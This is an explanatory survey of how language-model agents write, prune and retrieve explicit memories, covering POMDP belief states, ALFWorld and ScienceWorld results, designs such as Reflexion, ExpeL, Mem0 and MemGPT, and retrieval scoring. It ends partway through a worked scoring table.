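# Explicit memory stores for language-model agents: how past experience is retrieved, and whether it helps when the agent sees only part of its world

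## What is an explicit memory store, and when does an agent need one?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, such as repairing software or finding an object in a simulated house. An explicit memory store is a record that the agent keeps outside the model, such as a text file, a database or a folder of images. The agent writes what happened into the store and later reads back whatever seems useful.

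Agents have explicit memory stores because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while it works, so anything it finds out can influence a later decision only if it is included in the input. External memory is older than language-model agents. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) traces it to neural networks from 2014 and 2015 that could read from and write to external slots, and dates the rapid growth in memory designs for agents to 2023.

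### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation (the description of a room, a web page, a camera image), chooses an action and sees the result, which becomes part of its next observation. One attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. The recorded sequence of observations and actions in an episode is a trajectory, which Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write in essentially this form:

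τ = ⟨(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, aₙ)⟩

Here oₜ is the observation at step t and aₜ the action that followed it.

At each step, a model can consider only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text and images it can take in at once. In a short episode, the simplest form of memory is to keep the whole trajectory in the window. This in-context baseline, which uses the same model without a store, is the obvious alternative to any explicit store. It becomes less effective as the history grows. Longer inputs take more computation, and Du notes that models recall material in the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end. Once the window is full, older text must be removed or summarised, and repeated summarising tends to lose rare details that matter later.

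A store keeps the record elsewhere and brings back a part of it. Du describes such an agent with two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, xₜ is the current input, Mₜ is the contents of the store and gₜ is the goal. The reading operation R searches the store using the current input as a cue. The policy π, here the language model with its instructions, turns all of this into an action. In the second equation, the writing operation U takes the old store, the input, the action, the environment's feedback (oₜ in Du's notation) and any reward signal rₜ, and produces the new store. U may append, merge, correct or delete entries.

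The agent's actions determine what it has to record, and those records shape what it does next, so one false entry can spoil many later steps. Luo and colleagues also distinguish the whole repository from the portion that the agent retrieves at a given step. Only the retrieved portion reaches the model, so an entry that the search misses has no effect on that step's decision, however accurate it is.

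Many stores search by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that a separate model computes for a text or an image in such a way that similar items get similar lists. The common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists x and y when one treats them as arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

If each list has two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. An agent that needs a mug can therefore find the entry "saw a cup on the shelf", even though the entry doesn't contain the word "mug". Du points out that an index of embeddings can return the most similar record but cannot be used to determine what caused what.

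### Acting on part of the picture

A memory store is worth having when the current observation leaves out information relevant to the agent's choice. The standard mathematical model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate it with a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot maps its latest observation straight to an action, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same.

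A smaller example shows all the parts. A mug is in one of three closed cabinets, A, B or C, with equal probability. The agent can open one cabinet at a time, and each door swings shut afterwards, so that the kitchen looks the same as before. A POMDP has six components:

- S, the possible states of the world. Here there are three: the mug is in A, in B or in C.
- A, the actions: open A, open B, open C.
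- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. Opening a door moves nothing, so the state stays as it was with probability 1.
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. A cost of 1 per opening will do.
- Ω, the possible observations: "mug" or "empty".
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent sees "mug" with certainty if it opens the right cabinet and "empty" otherwise.

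The agent never receives the state s. It receives observations, and from these it can maintain a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief and the action to predict how likely each new state is. The factor O gives more weight to states that are more likely to produce the observation. The denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

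In the kitchen example, the agent starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose it opens A and finds it empty. The probability of that observation is 0 if the mug is in A and 1 if it is in B or C, so the numerators are 0, 1/3 and 1/3. Dividing by their sum, 2/3, gives the new belief (0, 1/2, 1/2).

With three cabinets, an agent that remembers which ones it has opened finds the mug on the first, second or third opening with equal probability, so it needs (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 openings on average. An agent that picks at random each time has a 1/3 chance of success at every attempt and needs 3 on average. An agent without memory that follows a fixed rule does even worse. If its rule is "open A", it finds the mug at once in a third of all episodes and never in the rest. Kaelbling and colleagues also mention such endless loops, and say that some randomness helps a memoryless agent escape them. Remembering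 saves more openings as the number of cabinets grows. With n cabinets, the average is (n + 1)/2 with memory and n with random picking, so 13 cabinets take 7 openings with memory and 13 with random picking.

The agent can rule out a cabinet for good only because the mug stays put and the agent's observations are accurate. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a case where actions sometimes fail. A robot moves along a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, but the robot stays where it is if the end of the row blocks its movement. It starts in one of the three non-goal squares, with equal probability. After one move east without seeing the goal, its belief over the four squares is (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second, it is (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). The robot is now probably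 at the eastern end, but the first two squares keep some probability because either move may have gone the wrong way. A memory store with the note "moved east twice" would contain the right facts, but its reader would still have to calculate these probabilities.

Once the agent has the belief state, it can discard the rest of its history. By the Markov property, the next state, the next observation and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. Any forecast is therefore an average over the possible current states, weighted by b, and the past affects that average only through b. The agent doesn't need its old records to update the belief either, since the update rule uses only the previous belief, the last action and the last observation. Two agents with the same belief, goal and time left have the same prospects, even if their pasts differ. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore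 call the belief state a sufficient statistic for the agent's past history and its initial belief.

The result assumes that the agent computes its belief correctly from the true T and O. A language-model agent has no table of either. In *What You Think Is What You See*, a paper on agents that take in images as well as text, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that even with such tables, finding the best plan over all possible beliefs is computationally intractable in general. They suggest that a model that reads its own history does something like approximate belief tracking. Du goes further and treats the store itself as the belief state.

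That is a loose analogy. Most stores hold statements about the past, such as "cabinet A: empty", and the model has to work out what remains possible. In the kitchen, nothing is lost this way, because a list of opened cabinets and the knowledge that there are three determine the belief exactly. The theory still provides a way to test any store, which is to check whether a competent reader could recover from it the probabilities that matter for the next action. Some designs record those probabilities directly.

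### Two jobs under one name

The note "cabinet A: empty" is useful for the rest of the episode. In the next episode, the mug may be in cabinet A, and the same note would mislead the agent. A note such as "a closed cabinet has to be opened before its contents appear" stays true in later episodes, though it doesn't give the mug's current location.

*EvoMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, separates the two uses by scope. In-episode memory keeps information from earlier steps of an attempt for use in later steps. Cross-episode memory carries reusable information from past attempts into later ones, and should omit details that applied only to a past attempt. The belief state directly describes the role of in-episode memory. The theory can be extended to cross-episode memory by treating the environment's unchanging rules as part of the hidden state, but few agents work that way.

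The two jobs are easy to confuse because the same software can do both. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single store that may already contain material from earlier tasks when an episode begins, and that fills with notes on the current task as the episode proceeds. The paper distinguishes the jobs by when the agent writes and reads, which may not be visible in the architecture. To find out what an experiment measured, a reader can check what the store contained at the start of each episode.

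| Kind of test | Contents of the store at the start | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Search or exploration with a fresh store | Nothing | Tracking hidden facts within an episode |
| New tasks after a collection phase | Notes or trajectories from earlier episodes | Reusing lessons across episodes |
| Repeated attempts at the identical task | Notes from the failed attempts | A mixture: lessons, and facts about a world that has not changed |
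| Questions about a past record | The record, or entries made from it | Keeping and finding information, with no action to choose |
| Oracle memory, where the experimenter supplies the correct entry | The right answer | Use of a memory once retrieval cannot fail |

Tests of repeated attempts need the most care. If the mug is in the same cabinet on the second try, an agent can succeed by remembering the cabinet, so its success is weak evidence that it has learned to search. Question tests have a different limitation, which is that a good score does not guarantee good overall performance. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), another survey, groups memory benchmarks into those that test how an agent keeps and updates information and those that test its overall performance in settings such as web search and tool use.

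### When partial observation does not call for memory

If the cabinet doors in the example stayed open, the agent could see which cabinets it had already tried. It would then need no memory, even though it still would not know where the mug was. Partial observation is common, but it is rarer for the missing information to lie in the agent's own past.

In *Semantic HELM*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023) tested a memory that describes in words what an agent has seen. They trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in several visual environments used to study partial observation. A policy without memory could solve all six of their standard tasks in MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds with a restricted view, and all eight tasks they chose from MiniWorld, a set of simple three-dimensional rooms and mazes. In Avalon, a survival game, the best agents with memory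 scored slightly higher than a memoryless one after 10 million steps, but the difference was not statistically significant. Memory did sometimes speed up learning.

Two other tasks did require memory. In MiniGrid-Memory, the agent sees an object in the first room and must choose the matching one of two objects at the end of a corridor, where the first object is out of sight. In the continuous recognition task of Psychlab, a suite modelled on psychology experiments, the agent sees a stream of objects on a screen and must indicate whether each has appeared before. An episode lasts about 2,000 steps and usually involves up to 50 objects. Always giving the same answer earns around 30 points, and two versions of Dreamer, a strong learning agent, did no better. Both had a memory mechanism but did not learn to use it for this task.

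These agents practised for millions of steps in the environments where they were later scored, so they had time to find habits that work without a record. A language model that enters an unfamiliar kitchen has had no such practice, so the results for individual tasks do not transfer to it. But the finding still means that the label "partially observed" is weak evidence that a test measures memory.

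*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether an environment is "memory improvable", meaning that agents do better when they receive more information about the state and everything else is held equal. In its example, Battleship on a five-by-five grid, the player is given one of three levels of information: only whether its last shot hit, a chart of all its earlier hits and misses ("perfect memory"), or the locations of the enemy's ships (full observation). Performance at the first level is the baseline, and performance with the chart shows how much memory alone could improve on it.

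In the mug example, the agent needs 3 openings on average if it picks at random, 2 if it has perfect memory, and 1 if it can see through the doors. Memory therefore closes half of the gap between picking at random and seeing through the doors. The other half remains because the agent has never observed where the mug is, and a record of the past can't contain what it never observed.

It is hard to compare agents with and without memory while holding everything else equal. In several simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that a network with memory and only partial information beat a memoryless network with complete information. Better knowledge of the state cannot explain this result, and the two networks differed in other ways that affected learning. Similarly, a retrieved trajectory may help a language-model agent because it contains a hidden fact, or merely because it shows the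 model what a valid command looks like.

### ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

Much of the evidence on memory in text comes from two simulated worlds. One is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text game built from household tasks in an existing visual simulator. There are six types of task: put an object somewhere, examine it under a lamp, clean it, heat it or cool it before putting it away, and put away two objects of the same kind. The test sets contain 140 tasks in rooms that also appear in training and 134 in new rooms.

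At the start, the agent reads a list of every receptacle in the room, from the fridge to the last drawer, but the list doesn't include their contents. Much as in the mug example, the agent doesn't know where objects are. To find out, it has to go to each receptacle and open it if it is closed. Every later observation covers only the agent's present location and the effect of its last action. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) track object locations in ALFWorld with the cabinet calculation. They start with equal probabilities over the receptacles where the game allows the object to be, then set the probability of each searched receptacle to zero and rescale the others.

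*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) offers a larger world with 30 tasks from the elementary school science curriculum, such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. It has ten connected locations and up to 200 types of object, and agents score between 0 and 1, with credit for intermediate steps. The agent cannot see into closed containers or distant rooms. In some tasks, a property of the material in front of it is also hidden. In one task, the agent must determine whether a metal fork conducts electricity, which a model may know from its training. In a paired task, the substance has an invented name, so the agent has to wire it into a circuit and see whether the bulb lights up. Notes from earlier episodes can supply the procedure for this experiment, but not its result.

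How much of ScienceWorld the agent can see depends on the settings. Kumar and colleagues switched on all the simplifications, so every container was already open and the agent could jump to any room in one step. They also observed that the locations of the objects needed for a task vary far less than in ALFWorld. ScienceWorld scores from two papers may therefore come from quite different memory problems.

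ALFWorld and ScienceWorld have become easy for strong models. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested on ScienceWorld in 2022 averaged 0.17. In 2026, Kumar and colleagues found that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, without any added memory, scored close to the maximum on ALFWorld and on the simplified ScienceWorld. A memory store can therefore add little to a strong model's score, and large gains in these environments are mostly limited to weaker models.

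The context window is not the obstacle there either, because Kumar and colleagues allowed 30 actions per ALFWorld episode, and a transcript of that length runs to a few pages. A store that tracks cabinets within one episode can help only if the model uses an orderly list better than the raw transcript. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, did better in some settings when given a plain record of what they had already seen, and improved more consistently when the record also included probabilities for what they had not seen.

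## What do agents write into memory, and what do they throw away?

An agent can retrieve only what was written to memory earlier. One short failed episode shows how much designs differ in what they keep. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, print the log of an ALFWorld agent that had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The room had two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other places to look. The agent searched the drawers and found a keychain in drawer 6. It then went to desk 1, which held a mug, a desk lamp, a credit card, a laptop, a pen and a pencil. It picked up the mug but left to look for a lamp elsewhere. Desk 2 had no lamp, but the agent reasoned as if it had found one there and tried twice to switch it on. The game returned "Nothing happens" both times, and the attempt failed.

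The simplest store keeps this log unchanged. When the episode ends, a program appends the log to the store without calling a model. Luo and colleagues call this level "storage" and describe two levels above it. In "reflection", a model turns one trajectory into a corrected or annotated entry. In "experience", a model compresses many similar trajectories into a far shorter set of rules.

### A self-criticism after each failure

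Reflexion was an early design at the middle level, and it wrote to memory after a failed attempt. ALFWorld reports only success, so Shinn and colleagues needed another way to detect failure. In one version, a language model classified the attempt. In the other, a fixed rule ended the attempt if the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. A model then received the log, the verdict and any earlier self-criticisms, and wrote down what went wrong and what to do next time. The program added this text to memory without merging it with older entries, and kept only the last three entries.

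After the mug episode, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The advice about the order is doubtful. Both objects had been in front of the agent, and looking for the mug first makes sense because the agent can carry it to the lamp. On the second attempt, the agent succeeded in three actions. It went straight to desk 1, took the mug and then switched on the lamp, which is the opposite of the order it had recommended. The useful part of the entry was probably the lamp's location, which was still correct only because the room had been reset to the same state.

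Self-criticism did not help the agent on every task. Shinn and colleagues stopped testing on WebShop, a simulated online shop, after four rounds of attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and its self-criticisms were unhelpful.

### Lessons drawn from many episodes

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, wanted lessons that would carry over to other tasks. Their agent first works through a set of training tasks, retrying failures in the manner of Reflexion, and saves every trajectory. Writing starts after this collection phase. A model call receives either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a batch of successes from different tasks, together with the current list of lessons. It can respond with four operations:

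- ADD a new lesson, which starts with an importance count of 2.
- EDIT an existing lesson, which raises its count by 1.
- UPVOTE a lesson, which also raises its count by 1.
- DOWNVOTE a lesson that is contradictory or redundant, which lowers its count by 1.

The program deletes a lesson when its count reaches 0, so two objections in a row remove a new lesson. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because even a successful trajectory can contain poor decisions and suggest a misleading lesson. In the prompt, they limit each call to four operations and tell the model not to mention particular attempts, so that every lesson stays general. The successful trajectories also remain in the store as worked examples.

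ExpeL needs a success before it can learn from a failure. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement and the separate training phase. After every task, a model reads the trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded, without access to the correct answer. Another prompt, which depends on the verdict, then extracts strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures. It writes these as several items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a content field. The program adds the new items to the store without merging them, a choice Ouyang and colleagues made to keep the effect of the items themselves visible. As a result, the store grows quickly, and *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which notes this growth, adds that the entries use many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

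If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the model will extract a bad plan as a strategy. One remedy in *ReasoningBank* is to have the agent attempt the same task several times and the model compare the attempts before writing to memory, so that an accidental success has less influence on what it stores.

### Procedures and programs

A lesson still leaves the agent to work out the steps. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores the steps themselves, mainly for agents that use websites. In the online version, a model judges each finished task, and the program writes to memory only if the model judges the task successful. A model is prompted to write routines, called workflows, that are smaller than the whole task, such as searching for a product. Placeholders replace specific values, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Each step of a workflow contains a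 description of the page, the reasoning behind the action and the action itself. The program appends the workflow to memory, and later workflows can build on it. For example, a routine for finding a place by its name became the first part of a routine for finding its zip code. If good examples already exist, an offline version puts all the examples from one website into a single prompt and writes the workflows before testing begins.

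This design stores nothing from unsuccessful runs. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticises this omission because failures, recoveries and inefficient successes also contain lessons.

Voyager (2023), an agent for the game Minecraft, stores its procedures as executable code. The model writes a program for the current task, runs it and revises it in response to errors. Once a separate model call confirms that the task is complete, Voyager saves the program under a short description in a library, where later programs can call it. Running the code is a stricter test than rereading advice, though it shows only that the program worked in that situation. The model also still has to choose which skill to use. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that a retrieved skill is still an input to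 a language model that decides each step.

### Facts and linked notes

Mem0 and A-MEM, both from 2025, are general-purpose stores that grew out of work on long conversations. *Auto-Dreamer* describes Mem0 as a layer that extracts single facts and preferences from interactions. When new messages arrive, a model lists the facts worth keeping, and the program looks up similar facts already in the store. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or changes nothing.

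A-MEM stores each new piece of content as a note, for which a model writes keywords, tags and a sentence of context. The program finds the most similar existing notes, and the model selects which to link to the new one. The model may also revise the descriptions of those older notes, so a new observation can change how the agent later finds and reads an old one.

The table applies each design to the mug episode. The Reflexion entry paraphrases what the agent wrote; the others are illustrations.

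| Design | Written after the failed attempt | Written after the successful retry |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | The full log, including the keychain in drawer 6 | A second log with three actions |
| Reflexion | Look for the lamp first; it is on desk 1 | Nothing |
| ExpeL | The log, but no lesson yet | A lesson from comparing the two logs: remember where you saw each tool |
| ReasoningBank | A pitfall: check that an object is present before using it | A strategy: go back to a place where you have already seen the object |
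| Agent Workflow Memory | Nothing | Go to {lamp location}, take {object}, use {lamp} |
| Voyager | Nothing | A function that carries out those three steps |
| Mem0 | Desk lamp 1 is on desk 1 | Nothing, as the fact has not changed |
| A-MEM | A note about the lamp, linked to other notes on the room | A note about the retry, linked to the first |

Mem0, a memory store built for conversations, can do badly in a household game. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own method and ten other memory and prompting methods on the game ALFWorld. With Qwen3.5-27B, an agent without memory succeeded in 61% of tasks and an agent with Mem0 in 12%. The Mem0 agent completed 89% of the tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, but no tasks of the other five types. Its complete failure on those five types may be due more to how the researchers connected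 Mem0 to the game than to the value of storing facts.

### Paging, and files that the agent edits itself

In all these designs, a fixed program controls when the agent writes to memory. MemGPT (2023) gives much of that control to the model. It borrows from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast main memory and its larger disk. The context window serves as main memory and an external archive as the disk, and the model moves text between them by calling functions. When the window is nearly full, the program inserts a warning so that the model can save what it still needs. The program then replaces the oldest messages in the window with a summary. The full messages stay in the archive, where the model can search for them.

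Many coding agents now use ordinary text files as a simpler form of memory. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and both the user and the agent can edit it. The agent needs no special memory software because it can change the file with the tools it already uses for code. The file has no fixed format and no set rule for merging new notes with old ones, so the model decides when to write, what to keep and which old lines to replace.

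Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how well models handle this freedom. They gave OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, full control to inspect, revise and delete its memory while it worked through ARC-AGI Stream, a long series of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. They ran it with four different models:

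| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four at first, but each later lost at least ten points from its peak. Two finished below the level they had reached without memory, and only Claude Sonnet 5 still had a gain at the end.

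### The damage done by rewriting

Repeated updates to memory can cause some of this decline, even when the experiences are good. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When the model processed all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. When it used the same solutions but updated its lessons after each puzzle, it could solve only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round.

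To find the harmful step, they varied what the model, again GPT-5.4, was allowed to do during an update. After 400 steps, accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old lessons in place, 50.0% when it could only add lessons, and 64.0% when it could also delete whole lessons. It reached 70.0% when the model could only add lessons and did not see the old ones while writing. Keeping the raw trajectories and writing no lessons gave 76.6%. Deletion therefore helped here, and rewriting was the problem. Each rewrite can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, and the next rewrite starts from the damaged version.

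The agents' own choices fit this result. When Zhang and colleagues let the model choose between keeping a raw episode, deleting an entry and merging episodes into a lesson, it mostly kept raw episodes. Its accuracy was about twice that of an agent that had to merge at every step.

Results were similar on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with the full set of trajectories in its context window, and between 58% and 85% with four kinds of distilled memory. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the results were more mixed, and distilled lessons gave the best score for two of the four models. In these comparisons, every memory entry was in the context window, which would be impossible for an agent with thousands of episodes.

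### Testing an entry before keeping it

Instead of repairing a store later, a program can refuse weak entries at the start. Yin and colleagues built such a filter, called Anchor. After an episode, a model picks up to five decisions that mattered, labels each as good or bad, and writes a hint for each. The program then returns to the recorded decision and computes the model's action probabilities twice, once without the hint (P) and once with it (Q). It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

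JS(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σₐ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)], where M = ½(P + Q)

The score is 0 bits if the hint changes nothing and 1 bit if the two distributions have no action in common. With two possible actions, a hint that raises the probability of one from 50% to 75% scores 0.049 bits. Anchor requires at least 0.05 bits for a hint from a good decision and 0.12 bits for a hint from a bad one. In the two-action case, 0.12 bits corresponds to a drop from 50% to about 13%.

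A move from 50% to 25% also scores 0.049 bits, so Anchor checks the direction of the shift as well as its size to determine whether a hint helps. A hint from a good decision must make the original action the top choice and raise its probability by at least 0.04. A hint from a bad decision must either lower the original action's probability by at least 0.10 or make another action the top choice.

Most hints failed to make much difference. Across 2,785 candidates from ALFWorld, the shifts clustered near zero. Yin and colleagues built stores from 200 tasks and tested them on 402 others with Qwen3.5-27B:

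| What the store kept | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| No memory | 61.2% |
| Every hint | 73.4% |
| Hints that passed the size test | 74.9% |
| Hints that passed both tests | 96.3% |

The filtered store had 41% fewer entries than the store with every hint. Nearly all of the improvement came from the direction test. Using only hints from good decisions gave 86.8%, and using only hints from bad decisions gave 83.8%, so the agent benefited from having both kinds.

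The filter needs a list of possible actions and the model's probabilities, which some commercial providers do not release. In ALFWorld it also scored only the first token of each action, so in the mug episode it could have detected that a hint changed "use desklamp 1" to "go to desk 1", but it could not have distinguished going to desk 1 from going to desk 2. The model itself assigns the labels "good" and "bad" in hindsight, and the mug episode shows how such judgements can be wrong.

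### Deleting to fit a limit

A memory store eventually fills up, even if the agent is selective about what it writes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists the common ways of making room: reducing the weight of older entries, removing those below an importance threshold, and learning a removal policy. Anchor merges similar entries, reduces the weight of stale ones, and deletes those with the lowest confidence when the store reaches its limit of 2,000 entries.

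In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) examined how much the choice of deletion rule matters. A GPT-5-mini agent worked through a series of ALFWorld tasks and stored a summary of each attempt. It could retrieve up to five entries at each step. Most of the stores were limited to 50 entries. Some used simple rules, such as deleting the oldest entry or a random one. Reddy's own method, TraceRetain, scored each entry by a weighted sum of features such as success, age, frequency of use and similarity to other entries, then deleted the one with the lowest score. One version used fixed weights, and the other used weights tuned by an automated search.

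| Store | 100 tasks (mean of two runs) | 200 tasks | 100 tasks with added noise | 50 new tasks, no further writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86 | 182 | 88 | 39 |
| Unlimited | 97.5 | 192 | 95 | 47 |
| 50 entries, oldest deleted | 96 | 190 | 94 | 48 |
| 50 entries, fixed weights | 97.5 | 190 | 96 | 48 |
| 50 entries, tuned weights | 96 | 192 | 97 | 49 |

Under normal conditions, having a memory mattered, but the choice of deletion rule made little difference. With random deletion, the agent also solved 96 of 100 tasks in each of the two runs. The differences between the limited stores could be due to chance, and because the agent solved about 96% of tasks with every memory, a better rule had little room to improve the result. An agent can delete half or three-quarters of its entries from these streams with no measurable loss in performance.

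For the noisy condition, Reddy followed each real entry with three false ones, which had the same task description but a failed trajectory, so the unlimited store grew to 400 entries. Success rates still did not differ clearly between stores, but retrieval quality did, measured as the share of retrieved entries that came from successful attempts at the same or a closely related task. From the normal to the noisy condition, this share fell from 20.2% to 12.4% for the unlimited store and from 15.8% to 3.8% for the store that deleted the oldest entries. The latter fell so far partly because, at four entries per episode, its 50 newest entries covered only the last 12 or 13 episodes. With tuned weights, the share barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%.

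Reddy acknowledges that the noise favours TraceRetain, since every false entry is marked as a failure and TraceRetain penalises failures. False entries that looked like successes would be a harder test. A rule that penalises failures would also delete the entries that Reflexion and ReasoningBank learn from.

### How abstract should an entry be?

If the next task in the room with the two desks is to find a credit card, the raw log of the mug episode is useful because it records that the agent saw one on desk 1. The self-criticism, the workflow and the stored fact about the lamp all omit the card, since it was irrelevant when the model wrote them. In a different house, a general procedure may be more useful than the log. Abstract memories take up less space and can transfer more widely, but the model has to decide what to keep before it knows the next task.

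Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Remember*, keep memories at several levels of detail and use the more detailed ones for tasks that resemble earlier ones. To test transfer to a less similar environment, they gave memories from ALFWorld to an agent in BabyAI, a grid world with different observations and actions. The agent succeeded in 16.67% of tasks without memory, 13.54% with detailed memories and 17.71% with abstract ones. This is the expected order, but the evidence is weak. The percentages match 16, 13 and 17 successes out of 96 tasks, which would mean the agent completed only one more task with abstract memories than with none.

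Their results within one environment show that the best level also depends on the world. With the small model Qwen3-8B, raw trajectories raised success on ALFWorld's new rooms from 56% to 72%, but lowered the average score on the ScienceWorld test set from 19.2 to 17.6 out of 100. Summaries of successes often hurt performance in ScienceWorld too, so Liang and colleagues used only reflections on failures there.

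They also trained a small model to write memories, rewarding the versions that led to quicker successes on later tasks. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the success rate on ALFWorld was 90.7% using the trained writer, 83.6% using the same writer before training, and 86.6% using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model without that training. A model can therefore partly learn what makes a good entry from how the entry affects later tasks, provided that those tasks resemble the ones in training.

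An agent can postpone deciding what to keep by storing the raw log on disk and writing short entries from it when needed. Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar, with raw episodes kept as the lasting evidence and abstraction optional. Disk space is cheap, but the right episode becomes harder to find as the archive grows.

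## How does an agent find the right memory?

A store with thousands of entries is useful only if the few that matter reach the context window in time. Most designs find them by comparing embeddings. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, describe a plain version of the method, called ExpRAG, in which the store holds complete trajectories from past episodes. It works as follows:

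1. When a trajectory τᵢ enters the store, a program computes the embedding eᵢ of a text that represents it, called the key. The key can be the whole trajectory or only its task description.
2. When the agent needs help, a program builds a query q from the task or from the recent history.
3. The same embedding model computes the query's embedding φ(q).
4. The program scores each trajectory by the product φ(q) · eᵢ, which equals the cosine similarity if both embeddings have length 1.
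5. The program selects the K trajectories with the highest scores, a step known as top-K retrieval.
6. It copies these trajectories into the prompt, marking which ones succeeded if it has that information, and the model chooses an action.

A larger K is more likely to include the right entry, but it also lengthens the prompt and can add distracting material. The wording of the query also affects which entries are retrieved. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), the program joins the task instruction to the beginning of the first observation and embeds the result. It then retrieves up to five past tasks of the same type. In ALFWorld, where the first observation lists the receptacles, such a query tends to retrieve tasks from rooms with similar furniture.

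Keyword search is an older alternative. The standard formula, BM25, scores an entry by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works well when the query contains the name of the thing the agent is looking for. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison over six tasks in which a single BM25 search averaged 48.8%, higher than every embedding method tested.

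An embedding model processes the query and the entries separately. This makes the search fast, because the program can embed all the entries in advance, but no model processes an entry and the query together. Some systems therefore add a reranking step, in which a second model processes the query with each entry on a shortlist and rescores the pair. Reranking cannot recover an entry that the first search left off the shortlist.

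### Recency and importance

Similarity takes no account of when something happened or how much it mattered. *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes 25 simulated characters in a small town, added both. Each character has a list of observations in plain language, and the program scores every entry on the list:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

- Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry. It falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Each retrieval resets the clock, so an old entry stays recent as long as the character keeps using it.
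- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the program creates the entry. Cleaning a room received a 2, and asking a crush out on a date an 8.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the query.

The program rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds them with every weight α set to 1, and puts as many of the top-scoring entries into the prompt as will fit. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

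Suppose an agent has the task "heat a mug and put it in the cabinet", and three of the entries in its store have these rescaled scores:

| Entry | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated an egg in the microwave | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Saw a mug in cabinet 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Cleaned a mug last week | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

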